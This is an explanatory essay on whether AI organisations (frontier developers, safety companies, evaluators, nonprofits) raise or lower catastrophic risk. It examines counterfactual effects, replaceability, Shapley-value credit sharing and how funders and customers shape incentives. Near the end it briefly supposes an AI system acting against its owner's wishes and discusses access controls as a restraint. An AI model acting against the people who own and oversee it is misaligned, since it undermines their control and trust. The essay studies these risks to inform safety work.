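# Whether an AI organisation raises or lowers catastrophic risk: idle and harmful trajectories compared

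## The claim that nonprofits tend to do nothing and AI companies tend to do harm

Artificial intelligence (AI) organisations range from companies that build the most capable models to charities with a handful of staff who study how those models could go wrong. Many of the people who found, fund or join them hope to reduce *catastrophic risk*, the probability that advanced AI causes a disaster on the scale of human extinction, permanent loss of human control or mass death. Despite these hopes, an organisation may lower the risk, leave it unchanged or raise it, and people who have spent years in the field disagree about which is typical.

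### An exchange in August 2025

In *Should you start a for-profit AI safety org?* (LessWrong, 15 August 2025), Kat Woods advised founders to try a nonprofit first. Woods runs the AI safety charity Nonlinear and has founded at least four charities. She argued that customers pull an organisation away from its purpose more strongly than donors do.

The post drew four comments, all part of one conversation. Dave Orr, whom the later post *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* quotes by name, began by defending business. He wrote that a company learns fast whether anyone wants its product, while a nonprofit can easily spend its time on work that sounds good to funders but has no effect on the real world. Woods answered that customers report on their own immediate problems and give no feedback about AI safety. Orr gave the counterexample of a good test of whether AI agents can act autonomously. If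 no AI company adopts the test, its builder has achieved nothing, so in this case selling the product and improving safety are much the same.

In Orr's experience, a very large number of NGOs have passionate staff but make no difference to the problem they exist to solve. He thought this was "the modal outcome for a new nonprofit", meaning the single most likely one. Woods, in a reply Orr did not answer, granted that profit and impact are more closely aligned in some companies than in others. But she wrote that the modal outcome for AI for-profits is probably "slightly increasing the odds AI kills everyone", whereas a typical nonprofit at least makes nothing worse.

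Both had a stake. Orr leads the Safeguards team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He previously worked on safety at Google DeepMind, and he sits on the board of a foundation. In *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, a recruitment post from the same month, he wrote that he had joined a few weeks earlier and that his team makes a real difference to safety. He evidently does not think that working at an AI company normally does harm. Woods was defending the kind of organisation she runs.

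### Three claims in one

The exchange contains three claims that a reader can accept or reject separately: that nonprofits tend to do nothing, that AI companies tend to do harm, and that one of these failures is worse than the other.

Orr's claim is about nonprofits in general, not AI nonprofits in particular, and he based it on long contact with NGOs through boards and funders. He was unsure that weak feedback is the cause, though he thought it played a large part. *What I didn’t expect about being a funder* gives some support for that explanation: a company that serves no need runs out of money, but a nonprofit with little impact can continue as long as it tells donors a compelling story. This is also a reason to be a little wary of Orr's impression. If idle nonprofits seldom close, they accumulate, and a board member will see a larger share of them in the sector than existed among the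 nonprofits founded in any given year. Nonprofits outside AI can sometimes count their results. Charity Science Health, which Woods co-founded, helped to vaccinate more than 200,000 children in India. An AI safety group has no equivalent number, so it is hard to tell whether it is idle.

The claim about companies is far more contentious. In the discussion under *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?*, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that almost all startups are good for the world. He attributed the harm to a very small set, mostly firms that bet on creating very powerful artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work people can do) or on speeding up research done by AI. Another participant first said that, as far as they could tell, every company founded by safety-conscious people had been net negative. They then narrowed this to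 "every generalist frontier AI company" and allowed that narrow firms with almost no chance of hastening AGI are probably beneficial. A third counted firms working on security, testing or the inner workings of models as positive, image and music generators as neutral or debatable, and firms that aim straight at AGI without a serious commitment to safety as negative.

Much of the disagreement disappears once each participant says which companies they mean. All three attribute the harm to firms that push general AI forward. They still disagree about Anthropic and companies like it, which the third participant called "debatable" and the second condemned.

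Habryka thinks Woods's claim is false of AI companies at large, since most of them build ordinary products. But he added that people in the AI safety community expect powerful AI sooner than other investors and founders do, and that this expectation is their advantage when they look for profit. He thinks it leads a surprising number of them to the businesses he considers harmful. The claim could therefore be right about the companies that readers of Woods's post would be inclined to start, even if it is wrong about the average AI company.

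Even for that narrower group, the evidence is thin. *AI safety needs startups*, a piece from the training organisation BlueDot, addresses the complaint that safety-minded companies abandon their mission, and argues that there are too few examples to call this an established pattern. It names Anthropic as the strongest example, saying that the company began with safety as its purpose and now accelerates the frontier, but notes that Anthropic has also used its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

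Few people would dispute that doing nothing is better than doing slight harm, but this ranking only compares one probable result with another. It leaves out every less probable result, as well as the money and labour that an idle nonprofit uses.

None of the three claims rests on a count of organisations. Orr said his came from experience, and Woods hedged hers with "Probably". A count would need a full list of AI organisations, including closed ones, and an estimate of how much each changed the chance of a disaster that has not happened. The list is feasible, although most organisations on it would be young. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on reducing these risks in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025. But there is no generally accepted method for estimating each organisation's effect. The claims are therefore best treated as informed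 guesses that are worth testing against particular cases but too weak to decide a case alone.

### What it means to raise or lower the risk

An organisation's *counterfactual effect* is the difference between catastrophic risk with the organisation and catastrophic risk without it:

counterfactual effect = P(catastrophe, with the organisation) − P(catastrophe, without it)

A positive number means harm. If the risk would be 10.00% without a certain company and is 10.01% with it, the company's counterfactual effect is +0.01 percentage points. Estimating the risk without the organisation requires a *comparison world*, an account of what would have happened had it not existed, including what its staff and money would have done instead. The choice of comparison world can greatly change the estimate. *There should be more AI safety orgs*, by a founder who admits to bias on the point, argues that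 existing groups grow too slowly to absorb the people who want to do safety work. If that is right, many of a new group's staff would otherwise have done little for safety, and the group deserves credit for most of what they achieve. It deserves much less credit if rival groups would have hired them.

An *idle organisation* spends money and labour without changing catastrophic risk through its own work. It still has an *opportunity cost*, the good that the same money and labour would have done elsewhere. A *harmful trajectory* is a course that raises catastrophic risk, usually by speeding up dangerous AI or weakening restraint.

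Woods's remark about companies makes most sense as a claim about their *default trajectory*, the course an organisation tends to take if nobody makes a special effort to resist its incentives. She did not think the outcome was fixed, since her post tells founders who must go for-profit to spend a lot of time and energy on protecting their original goal. The danger she had in mind was *mission drift*, the gradual replacement of an organisation's stated purpose by what its funders, customers or investors reward.

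*Acceleration* means bringing forward the date at which AI reaches a dangerous level of capability. Many people think it raises risk because it leaves less time for researchers to learn how to control such systems, legislatures to pass laws and governments to reach agreements. Habryka listed two harms besides shorter timelines: a more abrupt jump in capability once AI becomes powerful, and the loss of goodwill needed for political coordination.

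Acceleration does not make an organisation harmful by definition. Habryka was answering a post by a founder at Coordinal Research, which works on automating safety research. The founder asks about a startup that shortens timelines slightly but also solves a core problem in keeping superintelligent AI under control. Such a startup might lower the risk overall, so an assessor has to weigh the acceleration against the organisation's other effects.

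An organisation's most likely outcome can be a misleading guide to its *expected effect*, which is the average over all outcomes, each weighted by its probability. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a nonprofit has a 90% chance of changing nothing and a 10% chance of lowering catastrophic risk by 10 in a million. Its most likely outcome is no change, but its expected effect is 0.1 × (−10) = −1 in a million. Now suppose a company has an 80% chance of raising the risk by 1 in a million and a 20% chance of lowering it by 10 in a million. Its most likely outcome is harm, as Woods says, but its expected effect is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2 in a million, slightly better than the nonprofit's. If the company's less likely outcome were instead a rise of 10 in a million, its expected effect would be +2.8 in a million, much worse than the nonprofit's. So even if Woods and Orr are both right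 about the most likely outcomes, a funder would still not know which organisation to support.

Startup founders and their investors are used to reasoning in this way. *There should be more alignment-driven startups* tells founders to expect that "most will fail" and to try anyway, because success can be worth so much. The analogy with ordinary investing is imperfect because an investor can lose no more than the money invested. An AI company can fail at its safety purpose but succeed as a business, which would give it far more power to raise the risk than a bankrupt company has.

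### Which organisations the claim is about

"Nonprofit" and "for-profit" are legal forms. A nonprofit may earn a surplus but must spend it on its stated purpose rather than pay it out to owners. A for-profit company may pay its surplus to its owners. Anthropic is a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. *Don't default to nonprofit* (Carol N and Austin, 2026) describes the for-profit company as another legal structure for doing good, since a customer who buys a useful product also gains from the sale.

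An organisation's legal form indicates little about what it does, and the people arguing about harm mostly had activities in mind. The claim covers at least seven kinds of organisation.

| Kind | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Builds the most capable general AI models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind |
| Safety company | Sells products or services meant to make AI safer, without building frontier models itself | Goodfire, Gray Swan AI |
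| Supplier | Sells training data and tools to developers | Startups that build training environments |
| Research nonprofit | Studies how to understand and control AI systems | Redwood Research, Center for AI Safety |
| Evaluator | Tests models for dangerous abilities or behaviour | METR, Apollo Research |
| Advocacy group | Presses companies or governments to change their decisions | Future of Life Institute |
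| Funder | Gives money to the others | Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy |

Suppliers are the least familiar of these. A training environment is a simulated task in which a model practises and receives a score. Orr says "tons of startups" now try to sell these environments to the large developers, mostly as custom work under contract. These firms don't build frontier models themselves, but their products are used directly to train them.

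Advocacy groups differ by target. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* gives one example of pressure on companies and one of policy work. The first is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which scores companies on matters such as whistleblower protection, and the second is support for California's SB-53, a law on frontier AI. Funders act only through the organisations they fund. Similarly, the training programmes and incubators that *Sudhanshu Kasewa's quick takes* includes in a wider list of such organisations supply people and new organisations to the rest of the field, and seldom aim to work on the problem directly.

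Safety companies fit the claim worst. Woods's pessimism should cover them because they are for-profits, but the participant who sorted firms into groups put them on the positive side. *The case for AGI safety products* argues that such products are a reasonable idea if what customers reward is close to what reduces extreme risk, and "an actively bad idea" otherwise. Its author thinks some areas of safety work now plausibly meet that condition.

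An AI organisation's legal form can be a very poor guide to what it will achieve. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary only in 2019. Someone applying the claim to OpenAI in its first years would have predicted that it would most likely achieve nothing.

An assessor therefore has to look at the particular organisation, and the order of the questions matters because the later answers depend on the earlier ones:

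1. What would its staff, funders and customers have done if it had not existed?
2. Who pays it, and what do they reward?
3. If its own work changes nothing, what does it take from others who might have done some good?
4. By what routes could it speed up dangerous AI or weaken restraint?
5. If it competes with frontier developers, how does one more competitor change their behaviour?
6. Do the possible gains and harms, each weighted by its probability, add up to a lower risk or a higher one?
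7. What would keep it from drifting, and what evidence should persuade its leaders to stop?

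## Deciding what would have happened without the organisation

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the organisation, so an assessor has to construct a scenario for comparison. The basic possibilities are that nothing replaces the organisation, that a similar one replaces it, or that its staff and money strengthen existing organisations.

### One company in several worlds

Halyard is an invented company that builds frontier models and has a large safety team. Catastrophic risk with Halyard is 10.00%. Halyard adds 0.05 percentage points to the risk by hastening dangerous AI and removes 0.03 through its safety research. If Halyard had never existed and nothing had taken its place, the risk would be 9.98%. The other rows start from that figure and adjust it for what Halyard's people and money would have done instead.

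| If Halyard had not existed | Added by acceleration | Removed by safety research | Risk without Halyard | Halyard's counterfactual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing takes its place | 0 | 0 | 9.98% | +0.02 |
| A less careful company raises the same money | 0.05 | 0.01 | 10.02% | −0.02 |
| Existing developers get the money, existing safety groups get the researchers | 0.02 | 0.03 | 9.97% | +0.03 |
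| Existing developers get the money and put the researchers to work on more capable models | 0.03 | 0 | 10.01% | −0.01 |

Halyard does the same things in every row, but it is harmful in two and beneficial in the other two. The last two rows differ only in which jobs its researchers would have taken without it.

In practice an assessor will be unsure which row is right and should weight each row by its probability. Suppose there is a 20% chance that nothing replaces Halyard, a 50% chance that the less careful company does, and a 30% chance that the researchers go to safety groups. Halyard's expected effect is then 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.5 × (−0.02) + 0.3 × 0.03 = +0.003 points, a slight harm. Moving 10 percentage points from the safety groups to the less careful company changes the result to −0.002, a slight benefit, and I doubt anyone could defend one set of probabilities over the other.

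Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studied AI risk at the funder Open Philanthropy, faced this difficulty when he decided in 2025 to join Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he writes that the AI landscape looks worse to him when he imagines it without the company. But he warns that anyone who tries this has to consider what all of Anthropic's current staff would be doing instead. If a company has hired a large share of the people who care about safety, imagining the world without it is misleading if one removes those people too.

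The comparison also depends on when the organisation is removed. A founder is deciding whether to create a company, but a board considering closing an existing one needs a different comparison, because the company's published methods and its rivals will remain after it closes. Even if founding the company raised the risk, closing it could raise the risk further if its customers move to a more careless competitor.

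### Would someone else have done it?

*Replaceability* is the extent to which someone else would have done the same work. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours used to explain it with a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If the surgeon had chosen another career, someone else would probably have taken the post and saved many of the same patients, so the surgeon's counterfactual effect is well below 100 lives. People at AI companies can reason the same way about harm, arguing that if they don't build a system, a competitor will.

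80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) includes an apology for having sometimes presented replaceability too simply, including as a partial defence of harmful jobs. Replaceability implies that a person's true effect is smaller than the visible one, but not by how much. If the visible harm is great, the true harm may be half as large and still be great. Without that person, the employer may fail to fill the post, or may have to hire a runner-up who is much worse at the job. A runner-up who isn't hired will also do something else, which has its own effects.

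The same reasoning applies to companies. Without Halyard, its investors might have found no other team they trusted, or a substitute might have arrived two years later or been less competent. Each of these outcomes would reduce the benefit of useful work or the harm of dangerous work. A talented founder who enters a harmful business can therefore do more damage than the person who would otherwise have entered it.

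*AI safety needs startups* argues that founders underestimate how long a gap in the market can last. Online payments existed in the 1990s, but Stripe, which made them easy for programmers to add to a website, started only in 2010. Slack appeared in 2013, although people had been sending messages online since the 1980s. A founder who notices a missing safety product should not assume that someone else is about to build it, and having the product six months sooner could matter.

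The examples are hand-picked, since people seldom tell stories about gaps that several teams filled at once. If the point is right, though, it also applies to harmful products. If nobody else would have built a dangerous tool for ten years, its founder is responsible for ten years of its effects. Founders who call themselves irreplaceable when their product helps but replaceable when it harms should explain why the two markets differ.

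Without the organisation, another might have done much the same work, because gaps tend to last only where few people are looking for them, and many people are looking in frontier AI. The lag between leaders and followers gives a rough idea of how fast rivals could fill a gap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December 2026 and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

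These figures suggest that if one frontier developer disappeared today, the most capable models would arrive months later, not years. But followers copy the leaders' methods and raise money by pointing to the leaders' success, so without a leader the delay might be longer than their present lag implies. A lag measured in the crowded field of 2026 is also a poor guide to what would have happened if a company had been missing ten years earlier.

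### An imagined history without safety-minded founders

An assessor who starts the comparison before the organisation was founded has to imagine how a decade of events would have gone differently. David Manheim, who works on AI risk, tried this in a short piece of speculative fiction. He was responding to people who blame Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, for starting the AI race by getting future founders interested in the subject. In Manheim's history, Yudkowsky never talks to those founders, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never exist.

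In a scenario without the organisation, large language models still emerge from work on machine translation at Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese labs. In 2021 cloud providers quietly begin selling them as "Language Parroting Systems", a dull piece of office infrastructure. Models reach the scale of GPT-3.5 in 2025, about three years later than they really did. But computer hardware has kept improving, and once companies see the benefits of larger models, they spend billions of dollars within a couple of years. By 2028 the technology nearly matches fast forecasts from our own world. Hardly anyone has worked on safety, and people have already handed much of their infrastructure to systems they don't understand.

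Manheim concludes that without safety-minded founders, AI development would probably have started later but then progressed faster, with less attention to the danger and no extra time to prepare. Anyone who accepts this will judge the founders far more favourably than someone who assumes that the world would have been the same except for the absence of their three companies.

Manheim admits that the story is not evidence, but it is useful because it states assumptions that others can challenge. The steep climb, for example, needs plentiful chips. In the story, chips are plentiful partly because European competition regulators push ASML, the Dutch company with a monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines, into licensing its technology to other firms. That push has little to do with whether anyone worried about superintelligence, and without it the climb might be gentler.

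One reader offered a much less dramatic alternative. Their best guess was that a world without Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom would look much like ours in 2025, perhaps six months to a year behind and with less concern about doom. Manheim replied that this treats technology as predetermined and ignores how much founders shape their companies. No known fact rules out either version. An assessor can still write several alternative histories and check whether the organisation raises risk in all of them or lowers it in all of them. If the result varies, a confident verdict depends on which invented history the assessor chooses.

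### When either of two companies would have been enough

Replaceability is also an awkward defence when everyone in an industry can use it, because each person may be replaceable while the industry still does harm. *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference* (2014), by William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found 80,000 Hours, considers this defence in arguing for lucrative but morally controversial careers. A critic on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre replied that the participants in mortgage securitisation could not have undone the harm they caused, even if they had given away everything they ever earned.

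Suppose two AI companies, A and B, would each bring a dangerous system forward by 12 months alone, and also by 12 months together, because they duplicate each other's work. If A had not existed, B would still have brought the system forward by 12 months, so A's counterfactual effect is zero. B's is zero for the same reason. But if neither had existed, the system would have arrived 12 months later. Philosophers call such an outcome *overdetermined*, meaning that it had more than one sufficient cause.

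The *Shapley value*, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is a way to divide the 12 months. Imagine that the companies arrive one at a time, record what each adds on arrival, and average over all possible orders. If A comes first it adds 12 months, and if it comes second it adds nothing:

A's share = ½ × 12 + ½ × 0 = 6 months

B's share is also six. With n parties there are n! orders, and party i's share is

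φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

where the sum runs over all the orders, P is the set of parties that arrived before i in a given order, and v is the total effect a set of parties would have by itself.

The companies needn't be equal. If B alone would manage only six months, while A would manage 12 with or without B, A's counterfactual effect is six months and B's is zero, which leaves six of the 12 months unassigned. The Shapley shares are nine months for A and three for B. Counterfactual effects can also add up to more than the total. If A designs chips that only B can use, and B can do nothing without those chips, each has a counterfactual effect of 12 months, which adds up to 24. The Shapley shares are six months each.

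In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) prefers the Shapley method because its shares always sum to the total and equivalent parties get equal shares. In one of his examples, ten people each release a copy of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and the first release does all the damage, 10 million units. Each person's counterfactual damage is zero, because the others would still have released the model, but each person's Shapley share is a million. Manheim, in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, calls the method "indisputably correct" where people cooperate.

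Splitting credit evenly is certainly disputable as a guide to action. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a hundred trapped miners whom any four people can save by standing on a platform. Four are already going, and a fifth can either join them or save ten other people alone. An even split, which is also the Shapley division among five interchangeable rescuers, credits the fifth with 20 lives for joining. But if the fifth joins, the ten other people die and no additional miners are saved. To decide, the fifth rescuer needs to know the counterfactual effect of joining, which is zero.

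Sempere replies with an example in which 20 people can each do a separate project worth 10 units, or all take part in a joint project worth 100 that fails if anyone is missing. Each can say that joining makes a difference of 100, but if they all join, the world gets 100 units when it could have had 200. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) answers a similar puzzle by asking what the others will do. If they will join regardless, joining is the best choice for the person deciding. That is correct, but the group still gets the worse result. AI companies may be in the same position when each says, truthfully, that its rivals would carry on without it. Parfit advised asking, in such cases, whether one belongs to a group that could do better and whether one could persuade it to.

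So a founder deciding whether to start a company should use the counterfactual effect, with honest guesses about how others will respond. The Shapley value is better for dividing credit or blame for what several parties have already done, as a commenter on the 2026 post also noted. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) uses the Shapley value to apportion blame within a group, and describes earlier work that applied it to lawsuits with several wrongdoers. Courts can also impose joint and several liability, a harsher rule that makes one guilty party pay for the whole damage if the other cannot. Under that rule, A and B would each be responsible for all 12 months.

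Shapley shares also depend on which parties one counts. In Sempere's vaccination example, a charity's reminders lead an extra 500,000 people to use a government's clinics. The charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one party, and about 45,000 if it counts as ten indispensable agencies. Someone dividing the blame for acceleration would likewise have to decide whether to count investors, chipmakers and cloud providers.

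A and B can both be acting wrongly even if neither has a counterfactual effect. Parfit considered two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed. He argued in 1984 that each acts wrongly because each act belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. In a later draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he decided that this appeal to the group was unnecessary. In many such cases the others might hold back, so each single act has an expected effect. If there is a 10% chance that B will fail or stop, A's expected acceleration is 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 months. Parfit's conclusion that A should then hold back assumes that doing so has no downside, but a company that believes it is more careful than its rivals will say that holding back sacrifices a great deal.

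### Whether it should exist, whether to join and whether to fund

Halyard's counterfactual effect bears on whether Halyard should exist. A researcher with a job offer from Halyard needs a different calculation, because Halyard exists whether or not the researcher accepts. The researcher's effect is the risk if they accept minus the risk if Halyard hires the runner-up and the researcher does something else.

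Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is good for the world in expectation but isn't sure, and he says that whether it is good is "not a decisive crux" for working there. He knows people at institutions he considers much more likely to be harmful, and thinks some of them are right to stay because their own work does good.

The main objection, which Carlsmith raises himself, is that a new employee usually strengthens whatever the organisation is already doing, so someone who joins a harmful organisation should expect to do harm. He accepts this as a starting point but argues that the effects of the particular job can outweigh it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Halyard raises the risk by 0.02 points and that a new hire makes it a thousandth more effective at everything, which adds 0.00002 points. If the hire's safety research removes 0.00005 points and nobody else would have done that research,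 taking the job still lowers the risk.

That defence is much weaker for people whose job is to make models more capable. Samin writes in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* that dozens of people do such work at Anthropic because they think it is good for the company to be at the frontier, and that they would refuse the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. For them, whether to join does depend on how they judge the company, and Samin thinks they judge it wrongly. He grants that some staff do very useful safety research, but he still opposes working there in any role.

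A reader of Carlsmith's post complained that he had ignored the option of opposing the companies from outside by working for an international treaty. The complaint is about his choice of comparison. A safety job at Halyard can lower the risk and still be the wrong choice for someone who could lower it more elsewhere, and Carlsmith says that much of his uncertainty is about this. Comparing outcomes also doesn't settle whether it is acceptable to do harm that someone else would otherwise do. As 80,000 Hours pointed out, most non-consequentialist theories forbid shooting someone even if a hitman is about to do it anyway.

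Conversely, an applicant may add little by joining an excellent organisation. Sempere imagines a job worth 100 units, with three qualified applicants who would otherwise be idle. The employer's counterfactual effect is 100, but each applicant's is zero because another could fill the job.

For donors, the EA Forum's page on replaceability describes the question as whether someone else would have filled the charity's funding gap. Sempere gives an example in which the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bed nets. Without the foundation, the British government's aid department would have spent $500,000 on the nets. The department instead spends that money on something half as valuable. The foundation's counterfactual effect is therefore $1 million − $500,000 + $250,000, or $750,000 worth of nets.

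Investing in a company that is turning other investors away may change almost nothing, however good or bad the company is. The first donor to a group with no other prospects may decide whether it exists, and should then judge the organisation as a whole. Some donors will want to pay only for the safety work of an organisation they otherwise distrust. Their grant helps if the work would not have happened without it. If the organisation would have paid for the work anyway, the grant frees the same amount of its own money for its other work.

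## Reading an organisation's incentives from who pays it

Every organisation needs donors, customers or investors to keep paying for its work. If they want something other than lower catastrophic risk, the staff will come under pressure to supply it. An organisation's default trajectory depends largely on how strong that pressure is and what it leads the staff to do.

### Direction and speed

Woods advises trying a nonprofit first because she thinks pleasing funders distorts the work less than pleasing customers does. A nonprofit's staff do some things because funders like to see them done. But people who fund AI safety usually want to lower the risk too, so the work shifts only towards what they think is useful, which Woods calls a slight distortion. A company's staff have to please customers, who mostly want something that improves their own lives immediately, and she calls this distortion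 massive. She grants that a company can raise far more money and so move faster. But she sees no value in moving fast in the wrong direction, and she thinks people in this field can easily believe they are helping while they make things worse.

Suppose a nonprofit spends $2 million a year, 60% of it on work that lowers the risk and the rest on work with no effect. It does $1.2 million of useful work. A company spends $20 million, but its customers' demands leave only 10% for work that lowers the risk. It still does $2 million of useful work, more than the nonprofit. Now suppose another 20% of the company's spending raises the risk, and each harmful dollar undoes one useful dollar. The net result is $2 million − $4 million = −$2 million, and more investment would make it worse. Showing that customers distract a company from safety is therefore not enough for Woods's argument, unless the distraction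 is nearly total or some of what they buy is harmful.

She makes one exception. Theoretical research can be cheap, but other safety research costs so much that only a handful of funders could pay for it. If they have all refused, a company may be the founder's only remaining option, and the alternative to a distorted project is then no project at all.

### What customers can teach

Orr wrote that fast feedback from customers matters a great deal in testing and auditing, where the work has an effect only if somebody uses it, but may matter little in policy. Carol N and Austin, writing for the charitable funding platform Manifund, estimate that a nonprofit hears from its donors every three to 12 months, while a company can learn from its sales within days or even seconds. Customers also know whether the product works, whereas a grant-maker has to reason at a distance about what would be good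 for other people, some of them not yet born.

Sales also show that somebody wants to use a safety tool. A researcher who publishes a method has to hope that engineers at AI companies will read the paper and build the method into their systems. If the method is sold as a product, companies can adopt it through an ordinary purchase, which large companies know how to make.

Defenders of safety companies add that researchers at nonprofits have distractions too. They want papers at prestigious conferences, larger teams and the approval of grant-makers, any of which can keep them on the wrong problem for years. This weakens Woods's contrast but doesn't reverse it, because a researcher chasing publications will probably waste time, while a company chasing sales may build something dangerous.

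Grant-making is slow partly because funders wait for each other. In the discussion under Carol N and Austin's essay, Austin complained of "funder chicken", in which two funders each ask why the other isn't paying while the applicant waits for weeks or months. A staff member at Longview Philanthropy hoped that this would matter less once funders had plenty of money. Carol doubted it. She guessed that grant-makers hold back mainly to avoid harmful projects and a flood of poor ones, and more money would not change that. If she is right, some of the delay is useful, because it gives grant-makers time to ask whether a project could raise catastrophic risk, which customers have no reason to ask.

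### An evaluation that developers buy

Woods objects to the feedback argument because sales measure customers' satisfaction, and satisfied customers may be no safer. Orr gave the example of a test for autonomous AI agents. Woods replied that such tests quite likely measure nothing relevant to extinction, so their builders would feel they were making progress when they weren't.

Woods and Orr can both be right. Developers have to adopt the test, but a sale lowers the risk only if several other things are true:

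- The test detects an ability or tendency that could contribute to a catastrophe.
- The developer runs it on its most capable models, including those it has not released.
- The seller reports a bad result as readily as a good one.
- A bad result changes what the developer does, for instance by delaying a release.

A sale shows only that the developer wants the test, perhaps to reassure its own customers or to find faults that make the model annoying to use. *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?*, written by a founder, reports the objection that an evaluation company merely does the labs' work for them and helps them look safe.

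Honest reporting is the condition most vulnerable to the influence of whoever pays, and an experiment in another industry has tested that influence. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied industrial plants in India that chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. A randomly chosen group of plants instead had auditors who were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Under the new system, auditors reported more truthfully and the plants cut their pollution.

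The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in who paid. AI evaluation also differs in that developers often have no legal limit to meet, and outsiders who test a released model may expose a false report. But an assessor can still learn from Duflo and colleagues that examiners can routinely mislead the public, across a whole industry, when the firms they examine pay them.

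Apollo Research, which evaluates AI, asks clients to pay a fair market price but rules out any payment that depends on the result (*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). It also refuses separate grants and investments from organisations it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a client away from that client's evaluation. These rules remove the crudest incentives, but a client who dislikes a report can still hire a different evaluator next time.

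METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has taken no money from AI companies and does not accept donations from employees of frontier developers. This makes hiring harder because, as METR's founder, Barnes, explains, it has to compete with those same developers for staff.

Refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator fully independent either. METR uses significant free access to the companies' models, and it can't study unreleased systems unless their owners cooperate. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this affected the design of the exercise, which let participants leave silently. An assessor should therefore count access, free computing and goodwill as incentives, along with money.

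### What an organisation can sell, and to whom

Carol N and Austin reject the idea that a nonprofit is naturally closer to an altruistic purpose. They joke that an organisation's incentives would match such a purpose perfectly only if God bought certificates for the good it did. Otherwise, the goals its actions reveal tend to drift towards whatever brings in money, which means things a company can withhold from people who don't pay, or things a nonprofit's donors find convincing.

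The essay advises founders to ask who benefits from their work and whether any of those people can pay. Founders should consider charging those who can, and rely on donations only when nobody can. The essay lists work that fits this advice badly, such as research for publication, public advocacy and help for animals. It also says that a watchdog for AI companies probably shouldn't take their money, even though they could easily afford it.

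A nonprofit can charge its customers. Manifund, for example, mostly supports itself with a 5% fee on donations that pass through its platform, so it will shrink if donors stop finding it useful.

The essay's question helps a founder find income, but answering it can't establish that the product lowers catastrophic risk. Lower risk benefits everyone, and no seller can withhold it from people who don't pay. Customers are therefore always buying something else, such as fewer leaked files or cheaper insurance, and any reduction in catastrophic risk is a by-product. Carol N and Austin themselves warn that profit does not prove social value, since companies also make money from addictive products and from activities that harm third parties. An AI founder should also ask whether the people who pay could be better off while everyone else is in more danger.

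A founder who sells shares also has to satisfy investors. The essay suggests finding investors who share the mission, and describes public benefit corporation status as helpful but far from sufficient. In the discussion below it, the Longview staff member wrote that a company's board is much more constrained than a grant-maker and has incentives that lead away from impact. Austin worried more about founders' dependence on grant-makers. Someone who does valuable work at a nonprofit still has to hope that the evaluators notice. A successful company founder has money for the next project, though this is an advantage only if the founder still wants to reduce the risk by then.

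### Hobbhahn's warning and his case for safety products

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, has both warned strongly about safety companies and argued for them in detail. He gave the warning in a comment on *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* (Ho, 2023), a list of possible businesses by a founder who had left a recruiting company because of concern about AI. Ho advised founders to earn money in ways consistent with their mission, and Hobbhahn described how people who intend to do this can still go wrong.

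In one of his examples, a company sells a product only to pay for its safety research. When the product needs more attention, the leaders move their best people onto it, because the company would not survive without it. In another, a company plans to test the most advanced models, then finds that few organisations build them, while many customers with weaker models will pay well for tests of their own applications. Each change is easy to justify at the time as a way to help the company grow. Eventually some investors will have joined only for the product, and some staff will only want to ship it, so the leaders can no longer easily turn back.

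Another reader objected that these examples show only that people do better safety work when they don't have to worry about profit, which helps only if someone else will pay for the work. That is a fair reply to anyone who compares a real company with an ideally funded nonprofit, but it doesn't justify a company whose product has stopped contributing to safety.

Hobbhahn's 2026 essay, *The case for AGI safety products*, published as Apollo became a public benefit corporation, argues that some businesses can avoid this. He has in mind tools that would make AI safer once it can competently run research projects that take a human expert six months or more. The argument holds only if lessons from today's models apply to those later systems, and if solutions to customers' ordinary problems also help with the dangerous ones. Access controls, for example, protect a company against dishonest employees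 and might also restrain an AI system that acts against its owner's wishes.

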